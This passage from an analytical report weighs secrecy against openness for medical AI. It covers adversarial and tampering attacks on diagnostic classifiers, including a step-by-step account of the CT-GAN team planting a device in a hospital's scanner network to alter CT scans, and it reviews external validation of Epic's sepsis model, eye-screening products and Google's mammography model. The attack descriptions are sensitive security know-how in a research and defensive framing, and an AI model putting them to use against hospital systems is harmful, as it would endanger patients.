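The second of those papers on network security gives two explanations with different implications for secrecy. One is that real attackers lack the gradients and usually can't query the detector, which suggests that restricting access helps. The other is that simple changes that need no knowledge of the model are trivially easy to make. If those work, attackers have no reason to use gradients, whether or not the weights are public.

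### How much silence counts for

The lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that attacks are rare, because hospitals probably wouldn't notice an attack and tell the public. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) altered X-rays to fool a classifier that looked for one disease, and clinicians read 95.9% of them the same way as before. A doctor who disagrees with the classifier will normally assume it has made an ordinary mistake, since every classifier makes some.

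Hospitals also don't report many of the security problems they know about. NHS trusts investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data from 2021 onwards but referred only 409, or 14%, to the privacy regulator, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (2026). The gap shows that a public record can omit most of what hospitals know, though it doesn't measure concealment, because trusts don't have to refer minor breaches. The OECD's *AIM*, an international monitor of AI incidents, automatically scans the media, so it misses attacks that no journalist hears about.

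A rough calculation shows what silence can and can't rule out. If hospitals recognise a share d of attacks, and a share r of the recognised ones become public, the chance that n attacks leave no public trace is

P(no report) = (1 − d · r)ⁿ

Suppose that hospitals recognise one attack in ten and that 14% of recognised attacks become public, a figure borrowed from data breaches. The chance that none became public would be about 49% for 50 attacks but only 1.5% for 300. At these hypothetical rates, the absence of public reports is good evidence against hundreds of attacks but very weak evidence against a few dozen. If hospitals recognised only one attack in a hundred, there would be about a two-thirds chance that none of 300 attacks became public.

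Attacks on training data could take even longer to notice. Farhad Abtahi, who studies data poisoning, said in Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that problems may not become visible for months or years. His paper uses hypothetical cases and does not claim that anyone is currently poisoning medical AI.

### The attacks that hospitals do report

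Ransomware is much easier to notice, because the attackers lock a hospital's files and demand money. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory services for the NHS, cost the health service around £30 million, according to a researcher quoted by Healthcare in Europe. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reported that, two years after the attack, another trust had confirmed that its patients' data was stolen. If it takes that long to establish who lost data in a well-publicized attack, a subtle change to a few hundred images could stay hidden for much longer.

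Cyberattacks can do great damage to health services without targeting a classifier. According to The Record, staff at one London trust estimated that ransomware had delayed the entry of 161,560 pathology reports into patients' records as of early January 2026. Behrends's *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* describes a single phishing email that forced a county's health service back to pen and paper for months.

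In 2020 the security firm CybelAngel found more than 45 million medical images freely accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, according to Bortsova and colleagues. These images added to the supply that an attacker could use to train a surrogate model.

Attackers commonly get into clinical systems through suppliers, third-party software, old radiology equipment and staff who open malicious emails. Knowing a classifier's architecture doesn't help with any of these. Hiding the architecture might still deter other attackers, but incident records can't show how many people gave up or never tried.

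### Altering scans inside a hospital

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested, with a hospital's permission, how hard it would be to reach its CT scans before a radiologist saw them. One night they waited for cleaners to open the doors and found the scanner room. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, between the scanner's workstation and the network that stores the scans, and hid it under a floor panel. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it wirelessly from a waiting room about 20 metres away.

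Researchers scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and change the images. The scanner's workstation sent the scan over the network twice. One copy had no encryption. The other used a protocol that should have encrypted it, but the contents were still readable. Within ten minutes, the interception device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

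In a separate experiment, the researchers used software to add signs of lung cancer to some real patients' scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had signs added, and judged 94% of those whose scans had signs removed to be healthy. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second. A leading cancer-screening model got every altered scan wrong.

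Like Jia and Liao's ECG pattern, these scans were closer to forgeries than to adversarial examples, because they fooled the radiologists too. This is worse for the patient, since a second opinion from a human offers little protection. The attackers needed physical entry, network access and scans they could read and alter. They did not need the screening model's weights or architecture, so keeping every detail of the model secret would not have stopped them.

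Openness helped the attack in one respect, because Mirsky and colleagues trained their software on 888 CT scans from a free research dataset. Without public scans, they would have had to find others. But researchers also use that dataset to build and test cancer detectors. Properly encrypting the hospital's traffic would have blocked this route of attack while leaving the dataset public.

### Who finds flaws in closed devices

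The hospital test also revealed a flaw in closed software. Mirsky and colleagues were watching the network traffic, without the software supplier's code, and were surprised to find readable scans inside a supposedly encrypted connection. They reported the problem to the hospital and the supplier. They also mention a McAfee researcher who showed that outsiders could view and modify patients' scans through web portals. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed flaws in Philips' Brilliance CT scanners that took little skill to exploit, including passwords written permanently into the software.

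A more recent case involves the Contec CMS8000, a bedside vital-signs monitor. In January 2025 CISA warned that the monitor sent patient data to an internet address fixed in its firmware (built-in software) and could accept files from that address. An anonymous outside researcher had reported the flaws, and CISA confirmed them by examining the firmware. Contec supplied revised firmware, but CISA found that the problem remained. No working fix existed when the warning came out, so the FDA told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from networks and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring. The FDA knew of no injuries.

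These cases are evidence against the claim that secrecy keeps attackers out. The makers had not published their code, but outsiders found serious flaws by examining a device, its firmware or its network traffic, which a determined attacker could also obtain. Secrecy may have kept out less skilled attackers or slowed the search for flaws, but anyone who finds a password shared by every scanner has the password to all of them.

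The opposite claim, that secrecy delays the discovery of faults by people who would report them, is plausible but harder to prove. Open code helps only if someone competent reads it, but that person could search the source directly for a fixed address or password instead of first extracting and decoding the firmware. None of these cases includes a comparable open device, however, so they can't show how much sooner anyone would have found the flaws.

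Slow repairs are a better argument for temporary secrecy. Finlayson and colleagues warned in a 2018 preprint that flaws in medical software may persist for years because updates are so expensive for hospitals. In 2013, for example, most American hospitals still used a disease coding system from 1978, although its replacement had appeared in 1990. Publishing every detail of a flaw as soon as it is found could therefore give attackers a long time to use it. But hospitals can disconnect a dangerous monitor only if someone tells them about it. A researcher can give the full details to the maker and the regulator first, and warn hospitals before a repair is ready.

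Those flaws were visible in code or traffic. A classifier that misses atrial fibrillation more often in older patients may contain no suspicious code, and its network traffic would look normal, so an outsider would find the fault only through external validation.

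## Independent tests of closed products in clinical use

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

External validation does not require a model's weights, and it has found serious faults in products that doctors were already using. The best-known case involves a model that Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, has offered hospitals since 2018. The model predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It calculates a new score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets.

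In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores over 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the record contained a relevant diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of each other. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

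Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documents, and tests it had reported with other health systems, gave 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised alerts in about 6,100 stays without sepsis, roughly seven false alarms for every correct one. Only 183 of the correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors had already recognised most of the others.

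Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases of sepsis. It could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. Administrators at customer hospitals could see its full formula and inputs, and customers could read about its training and accuracy on a private website. The Michigan researchers worked at a hospital with this form of controlled access. They objected to the limits on what everyone else could see, writing that the spread of proprietary models had created an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

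### Whether the formula would have revealed the cause

The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. A person can read such a formula line by line, which is impossible with a large neural network. Inspecting a model's internals should therefore be most likely to reveal why it fails when the model is as simple as this one.

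*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes that researchers suspect: the model used antibiotics as an input, its developers compared its predictions with non-clinical labels, and it did not generalise well to other hospitals.

Using antibiotic orders to calculate a sepsis score is a problem because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a patient's temperature and blood pressure give a score of 4. The doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, which raises the score to 7 and triggers an alert. Three hours later, the patient meets the full definition of sepsis. A test that counts any alert before that point as a success would include this one, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert.

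An administrator who saw antibiotic orders in the list of inputs could have guessed at this problem within minutes. Measuring its size requires timestamped patient records, so that a tester can separate the scores from before and after the doctor acted. A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults made this kind of comparison. The model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

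An outsider could have used Epic's development records, but not the model's weights, to learn how its developers decided which patients to label as having sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

The weights also couldn't show how well the model would perform at different hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that included nine networked hospitals and found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the first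 version have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. TechTarget covered a review of Epic's tools that put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. Hundreds of hospitals had access to the model's internals, which could have exposed one of the three suspected causes early, but the public learned of the failure from patient outcomes.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It combines many small decision trees, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis and adapts to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients.

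The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Two people from Epic told the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that the company's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time an outside test supported the vendor's figures. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. They could therefore check, without looking inside the new version, that it did more than follow the doctors' suspicions.

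The results are less impressive for nurses who have to respond to the alerts. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour in such cases. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

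Even the AUC depends on what the tester counts. A patient who stays for a week gets more than 600 scores. The AUC ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 when each stay counts as one prediction, but from 0.72 to 0.83 when each score counts separately and is judged on whether sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. A vendor and a critic could therefore appear to contradict each other while both quoting accurate figures for the same model and the same patients.

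The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital can't safely use another's threshold. Each health system had also fitted the model to its own patients, so the results don't show how the unfitted version would perform. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, so publishing a product's fault doesn't ensure that hospitals stop using it.

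### Seven eye-screening products identified only by letters

A hospital that already uses Epic's model can test it on its own patients, but researchers who want to compare rival products need several vendors to cooperate. For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues invited 23 companies that make software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Five completed the study and supplied seven algorithms, all of which had regulatory approval or were in clinical use somewhere.

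The researchers had 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent a workstation with its software installed and locked. The workstations ran without an internet connection or access to the human grades, and the team securely erased the workstations at the end. The test didn't require the companies to hand over source code or design details, or the hospitals to send patients' images to the companies.

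Measured against the hospitals' original grades, the algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Some of the apparent errors may have been the human graders' mistakes, so specialists regraded 7,379 of the images without seeing the earlier grades. Against this stricter standard, the hospitals' graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Every algorithm except G was significantly worse than the graders on at least one of the two measures. Algorithms E and F had a higher sensitivity (93%) but raised more false alarms.

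The most worrying result was for proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and can cause blindness. In the regraded images that were clear enough to read, the human graders caught every case, while Algorithm A caught 74%.

The paper names the five companies whose products were tested, but the researchers had agreed beforehand not to reveal which results belonged to which company, so nobody outside the study can tell which product is algorithm A. A clinic that owned one of the five products would learn only that it might be missing a quarter of the most urgent cases. The results cast equal suspicion on all five companies and none on the 18 that didn't complete the study.

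The low sensitivities may partly reflect the veterans' hospitals' practice of referring patients with any retinopathy, however mild, since mild disease is hard to see. Image quality also differed between sites. Graders could not read the images from 16% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2% in Atlanta, where staff routinely dilated patients' pupils. Before the test, the companies knew the referral rule and could ask for details of the cameras and adjust their software.

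### How England tested closed software on private images

England's diabetic eye screening programme needs people to grade about 13 million images a year, and software could do much of the first sorting. *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test vendors' products before the programme buys any. The vendors did not want to reveal their software, and the hospital could not give them its patients' images, so the team ran the software where the images were held.

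Each vendor first signed an agreement to use a set of sample images only for testing and to delete them afterwards. The sample contained 6,268 images from 1,000 earlier screening visits by people who were not in the main test. It came without human grades, so a vendor could check that its software worked on this programme's images but couldn't measure how accurate it was.

The vendor then packed its software into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run on another computer. The container had to read a list of images from one file and write its answers to another. The researchers signed a confidentiality agreement covering the software if the vendor asked for one.

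Next, the team ran the container on a secure server inside an east London hospital trust and compared its outputs on the sample images with those the vendor had obtained on its own machine. If the two sets differed, the vendor fixed the fault and sent a new container. This check meant that a vendor could not later blame a poor result on faulty installation, and that the researchers knew they were testing the product as the vendor ran it.

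Containers that passed processed the main dataset offline, one at a time. The human grades and the patients' ages and ethnicities were stored elsewhere. After each product finished, the team exported only its answers and coded visit numbers, which statisticians at another institution matched to the grades. The vendors never saw the main images.

A container doesn't hide its contents from whoever runs the server, so the vendors still had to trust the hospital and the confidentiality agreement. But the researchers could run more than a million images through each product without the vendors having to open an online service to strangers.

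The security rules slowed the work. Vendors' software was installed and verified 96 to 460 days after they were invited, partly because several vendors had to adapt cloud software to run offline. The slowest product would have needed 105 days to process the images, but running several copies at once cut this to 15 days. Fajtl and colleagues think a secure cloud platform would have avoided many of these problems.

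### Eight named products, by severity of disease

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) named every product when they published their results in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. Eight of the 25 invited vendors took part. The test covered about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in 2021 and 2022.

The study had to be large because the most dangerous disease, proliferative retinopathy, appeared in only about 1% of visits. If a product detects 96% of 100 such cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 90% to 99%. With 600 cases, the range narrows to between 94% and 97%. The researchers needed 200,000 visits to get similar precision for White, Black and South Asian patients.

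The table gives the share of visits each product flagged, grouped by the human graders' final decision. Maculopathy is damage to the centre of the retina, and the English programme refers patients who have it even if their retinopathy is mild.

| Product | Proliferative | Moderate to severe | Mild with maculopathy | No visible disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 61.4% |
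| EyeArt | 99.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 26.4% |
| DRISTi | 98.7% | 98.0% | 83.7% | 38.9% |
| Retmarker | 97.7% | 96.7% | 79.5% | 18.2% |
| Eyecheckup | 97.5% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 50.6% |
| Remidio | 97.1% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 96.8% | 98.4% | 79.9% | 4.3% |
| OphtAI | 95.8% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 13.2% |

All eight did at least as well on the two severe grades as the programme's first human graders, who referred 95.8% of patients with proliferative disease and 95.4% of those with moderate to severe disease. The comparison is biased in the graders' favour, because some of their decisions became the final grade without a second check.

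The last column shows what high sensitivity can cost. NEC's software missed about 10 of the 1,978 proliferative cases and MONA's about 63, but NEC's would have sent three in five people with no visible disease to a human grader. A programme with plenty of graders might prefer NEC, and one with few might prefer MONA. Buyers can make this choice only if the results have names attached. (The table counts an image that the software could not read as flagged, so a product that failed on every image would score 100% in all four columns.)

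For the two severe grades, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than 2 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or deprivation, though the gap reached 7 points in the oldest patients. Rudnicka and colleagues' conclusion that performance was equitable is reasonable for severe disease, but some gaps appear when the milder referable cases are included. Retmarker detected 87.6% of all referable disease in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients, and DRISTi detected 91.0% and 83.9%.

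Some of this gap arises because Black patients' referable disease was more often the mild kind that products tend to miss. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that this explains less than two of Retmarker's seven points. The rest could come from how retinal pigment affects the images, from the patients in the training data or from something else, and the test could not show which.

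False alarms varied much more. Among people who did not need referral, DRISTi flagged 25% of those aged 30 to 44 and 66% of those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils make older people's images harder for both humans and software to read.

### Who did not take part, and why

Eight of 25 vendors took part, but the records that Fajtl and colleagues published are more complicated than 17 refusals. The team first identified 54 products and ruled out 32 as ineligible because they lacked the required European certification. It invited the makers of the other 22, and three more vendors joined later.

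Of the 17 vendors that dropped out, 12 never replied or stopped replying, and one could not run its software offline. The other four were not confident that their product would do well on these images, could not deliver it within six months, or had a product that did not give results specific to diabetic retinopathy. Only the last of these reasons clearly concerns eligibility. Some of the 12 unresponsive vendors may also have been ineligible, because the team was unsure whether seven of the 22 products had the right certificate.

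A Tanzanian comparison from August 2026 had even fewer participants. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports that researchers identified 26 products, of which four met the criteria, agreed to take part and allowed open publication. In its summary, the centre says that several developers declined or did not respond, but not how many of the other 22 products were excluded for that reason and how many were ineligible.

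Low participation can make closed products look better than they are. Suppose that 10 of 25 products have a sensitivity of 95% and 15 have a sensitivity of 80%, for an average of 86%. If vendors know roughly how good their products are, perhaps six of the better ones and two of the weaker ones will take part. The average of the eight tested products is then about 91%. Each product's result is still correct, so a hospital choosing among the eight is not misled, but it would be wrong to assume that the other 17 are about as good.

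The bias could also run the other way. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues acknowledge in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (2025) that another test is a commercial risk for a company that already has favourable data. A company with a strong, established product may have more to lose than a newcomer. Companies that decline one study may also still take part in another. Google, Thirona and EyRIS were invited to the English study and did not take part, but *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) compares their products by name in remote Western Australia.

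### The same products in London and Kilimanjaro

The Tanzanian researchers used 2,068 photographs from 689 people with diabetes in the Kilimanjaro region, and graders from the English programme supplied the correct answers. Three of the four vendors had also taken part in the English study. The table compares their results. It counts people as needing referral if the human graders could not read their images.

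| Product | Sensitivity, London | Specificity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio (Medios) | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| SELENA+ | Not tested | Not tested | 91.8% | 72.9% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three shared products in London and the lowest in Tanzania. Its specificity was the lowest of the three in London and the highest in Tanzania. Changing a product's cut-off can produce this pattern by raising one measure and lowering the other, so the vendors may have supplied different settings or versions. Six of the eight products in the English study had a second approved threshold. The models themselves may also have performed differently on the two groups of patients and cameras. Testers with the output scores could compare AUCs to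 help distinguish between these explanations.

The products detected severe cases more easily. Three found all 93 people with proliferative disease, and SELENA+ missed one. With so few cases, that difference means very little, and the researchers did not design the study to identify the best product. *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2025) explains that they had already chosen SELENA+ for their own screening programme, but the published results do not favour it.

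More than half of the Tanzanian participants had referable disease, compared with about one in eight visits in London. Even a product with the same sensitivity and specificity in both places would be right much more often when it flagged someone in Tanzania. This is another reason a buyer needs results from a population like its own.

### Anonymity, contracts and the case for naming products

Cleland and colleagues propose that comparative tests admit only companies that agree to be named in the published results. They compare the American results to a report of a cancer trial that leaves out which drug prolonged life. Under their plan, researchers would also publish a list of every company invited and how it responded, set the pass mark in advance, and repeat the test for new products and versions. Journals would require authors to name the products, and health services would look for such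 studies when deciding what to buy. Several of the proposal's authors also ran the English study, so they are partly defending their own method.

The few available figures don't suggest that companies stay away when they cannot be anonymous. Eight of 25 invited companies (32%) completed the English study, which named them, compared with five of 23 (22%) in the American study, which offered anonymity. Three of those five, the makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker, later took part under their own names in England. However, the studies differed in other ways, and the chance of selling to a national screening programme may have persuaded vendors to accept the risk of being named.

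That suggests a stronger measure than Cleland and colleagues propose. A screening programme could refuse to consider any product whose maker had declined a named test. A vendor that stayed silent would then lose the sale, whereas silence now has little consequence. The rule would need exceptions for products that technically cannot take part, or small companies would be excluded for lacking an offline version.

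Contracts can also limit what outsiders publish. The American researchers agreed before the study not to reveal which algorithm belonged to which company. The English agreements restricted what vendors could do with the sample images and what researchers could reveal about the software, but allowed the team to publish each product's accuracy. Neither study describes a contract that banned publication of its results altogether, but this is weak evidence that such bans are rare, because a study under an effective ban would not have been published.

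None of these restrictions does much for security. Learning that a product misses a quarter of proliferative cases is no use to an attacker, since it reveals no gradients and does not help train a surrogate. It might tell a fraudster which product makes the most mistakes, but patients whose disease the product misses need that information far more urgently.

### What accuracy tests leave open

With enough patients and reliable human grades, testers who see only a product's answers can measure its accuracy and compare its performance between groups. They can also test some explanations, as the researchers did when they discarded Epic's scores produced after a doctor's order. But they have to guess the right explanation before they can test it, and white-box access could help them find ones they had not considered.

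Overlap between training and test data is harder to rule out. A product trained on the tester's images may recognise them and appear more accurate than it is. The English and American researchers say that none of their images were used to develop any of the products. Keeping the test images private makes this more credible, but accuracy figures can't confirm it. NEC, for example, entered a product in the English test and also supplies the software in which the programme stores its images. This isn't evidence of overlap, but NEC's training records could show whether there was any.

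The makeup of a product's training data may be private even when some of the images are widely shared. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a 2026 test of Remidio's product in Liberia, reports that the product's developers used more than 200,000 images, including some from established collections. The ages, sexes and ethnicities of the people in those images are proprietary, and the investigators did not have full details. Although they could measure how well the product worked on Liberian patients, they could not check how many similar patients were in its training data.

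These studies measured accuracy on images and records from routine care, so their results also provide little evidence of how a product would perform under attack. Testers could run query attacks on the containers in the English platform if the vendors agreed. A successful attack would reveal a weakness, but a better attack might still work if the first one failed.

Each result also applies only to the version tested. The English study tested EyeArt 3.0.0 and OphtAI 2.3, among others, and its findings appeared three years after the last patient's visit. An update can improve a product, as Epic's did, or make it worse for some patients without anyone outside the company noticing. A hospital could catch such changes cheaply by running the product on the same private set of a thousand old cases after each update. If the answers differ, the hospital has a reason to repeat the full test.

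## Surveys of papers and regulatory files: what outsiders can check or reproduce

### The dispute over Google's breast-screening model

A hospital can test how well a product works by running it on its own patients, but anyone checking how a company arrived at a published accuracy figure must rely on what the company discloses in papers and regulatory files. The best-known argument about how much to disclose began in January 2020, when Scott McKinney and other Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their model for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) outperformed radiologists in some settings. They did not release the code or the trained model.

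Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that this made the result impossible to reproduce. Google had explained that its training code had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", and that its written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software. The critics found gaps in that description. The table shows which training settings Google had given for each of the system's three networks, called the lesion, breast and case models.

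| Model | Learning rate | Schedule | Optimizer | Momentum | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Not given | Not given | Gradient descent with momentum | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| Breast | 0.0001 | Given | Adam | Does not apply | Unclear | 120,000 |
| Case | Not given | Not given | Not given | Does not apply | 2 | Not given |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the schedule says how that size changes during training. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, and momentum is how much of one adjustment carries over into the next. The batch size is the number of examples the network sees before each adjustment. An epoch is one pass through the training data. (120,000 passes would be implausibly many, so that figure probably counts adjustments.)

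Eight of the 16 entries that apply are missing. Trying just three values for each would mean training 6,561 combinations. An experienced researcher would not try them all, but if their version did worse than Google's, they could not tell whether they had chosen the wrong settings or Google's figure was too high. Google also left out the settings for data augmentation (random changes to training images that add variety), which can considerably affect performance.

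Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted Google to release the code, even if it would not run elsewhere, and the trained model. If the patient data had to stay private, Google could publish the model's predictions and the correct labels so that others could redo the statistics. At a minimum, the critics wanted some way for a few highly trained independent investigators to get the data and verify the analysis, which is a form of controlled access.

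### Google's reasons for withholding

Google's reply first addressed the data, which Google did not own. One of the two datasets came from a US hospital system. Its ethics board had judged that the benefits outweighed the small privacy risk of giving de-identified records to one trusted company, but had not considered releasing them publicly. The larger dataset came from OPTIMAM, a British collection that Google had helped fund. Google said any researcher could apply for access to it.

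Applying for OPTIMAM does not guarantee full access. Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, write that only partnering academic groups can get part of the dataset. Park's team received 11,633 screening studies from 5,999 patients and tested its own mammography model on them. Controlled access to the images is therefore enough for serious external validation, but nobody can use them to check Google's result without Google's model.

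On the code, Google answered that most of the work built on components it had already made public, including the ResNet and MobileNet architectures. Much of the rest moved data and coordinated training across Google's own computers, and Google thought this code was of little use to anyone else. Researchers could still have learned from reading it, for example by finding the missing learning rates, though Google may well be right that they would have gained little from running it.

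This reason has nothing to do with security. In giving it, Google even named architectures it had used, a kind of detail that Bortsova and colleagues advise makers of security-critical systems to hide.

Google objected to releasing a version of the model that others could run. Regulators commonly class such software as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could lead to misuse. For example, a clinic might download it and use it on patients before it was approved. It was also unsettled who is liable when medical AI causes harm, and Google thought unrestricted access could put patients, doctors and developers at risk. These are good reasons not to post the model on a public website, but much weaker reasons not to lend it to a few research groups under a contract that forbids clinical use. The makers of eye-screening software lent theirs this way, sending locked workstations to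 American researchers.

The commercial objection was that developing medical technology has to remain financially sustainable, and Google suggested a comparison with drugs and hardware devices. The concern is real, because a competitor who obtained the weights could copy the product for almost nothing. But drug companies disclose the structure of their molecules and rely on patents to prevent copying, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour secrecy. A confidentiality agreement would solve most of the problem, unless the investigators also worked for a competitor.

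Google's only argument about attackers was that the model's learned parameters might expose properties of the training data, which was private or under restricted access. It therefore considered sharing the model openly premature. Later experiments have confirmed that models can reveal whether someone's data was used in training, especially for unusual patients. Haibe-Kains and colleagues had anticipated this objection and recommended differential privacy, which reduces the leakage but can also reduce accuracy. Controlled access limits how many people could attempt such an attack. Investigators who send their images to a server that Google runs, or use a locked machine, don't need to receive the weights in usable form.

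In its reply, Google objected only to sharing the model openly or without restriction. It did not argue that openness would help anyone fool the model, and it gave no reason why a few named investigators could not have tested it.

Google thanked the critics for noticing the missing settings and published an addendum with the details they had asked for and more information about data augmentation. The addendum made it easier to build a similar system, but Google still withheld the code, the weights and the US images, so outsiders could not rerun the finished model or repeat the US part of the study.

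### How often health AI papers share code

Most papers on health AI don't share their code either. In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) examined 2,610 papers from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 528 came from three conferences on machine learning in health care (CHIL, ML4H and MLHC), and 2,082 were open-access papers from PubMed. A program searched each paper's main text for mentions of GitHub, GitLab, Zenodo or Colab, where researchers usually post code.

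Fewer than 20% of the PubMed papers mentioned one of these sites, and that share hardly changed over the period. The rates were higher for conference papers and rose over time, but at least 58% of recent MLHC papers still had no link. Wu and colleagues think CHIL and ML4H may have had higher rates than MLHC because of stricter sharing requirements. That is plausible, but the survey can't separate the effect of each conference's rules from the habits of the people who submit to it.

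A link to code is weak evidence that a result can be reproduced. The code may be incomplete, fail to run or have little to do with the paper's method, and the search program also counts papers that only mention someone else's software. Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand, of which the program had flagged seven. From the error rates they report, five of those seven shared code and two did not. The program also missed two papers that shared code, so its estimate of 23% matched the hand count only because the errors cancelled out. With only 30 papers, that rate is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 41%.

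The main estimate, that 74% of papers either used private data or did not share code, is probably too high, because in the hand-checked sample the program recognised only nine of the 15 papers that used public data.

Papers from industry shared code only slightly less often than papers from universities and hospitals, which usually have no product to protect, so companies' secrecy doesn't explain most of the missing code. The survey did not record reasons, but lack of time and of any obligation to share seem likelier explanations than fear of attackers. Wu and colleagues argue that sharing code generally poses no privacy risk and that journals could require it from academics.

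Code can reveal mistakes that are hard to find otherwise. Wu and colleagues report that other researchers found one such mistake, leakage of test data into training, in models for predicting premature birth and detecting COVID-19. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pregnancies, 100 of which ended early. To balance the two groups, the developer creates eight slightly altered copies of each early-birth record, then splits the data at random into training and test sets. Most early births in the test set now have near-copies in the training set, so the model recognises them and its test results look excellent.

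Someone with the code could spot this by seeing that the copying comes before the splitting. A paper might mention both steps without giving their order. External validation would show that the model did worse at another hospital, but the cause could also be different patients.

### What two companies withheld in 2025 and 2026

Companies still give some of Google's reasons for withholding code. *Beyond Size and Growth* (Bodard, Baudot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the French company Median Technologies that finds nodules in lung CT scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. It had an AUC of 0.98 on 2,159 patients from a large American screening trial and 0.945 on a separate group of 273. The company withholds the model's code because the code depends on internal tools and because of patent filings. The paper cites Haibe-Kains and colleagues on transparency and, much as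 Google did, offers a thorough written description instead.

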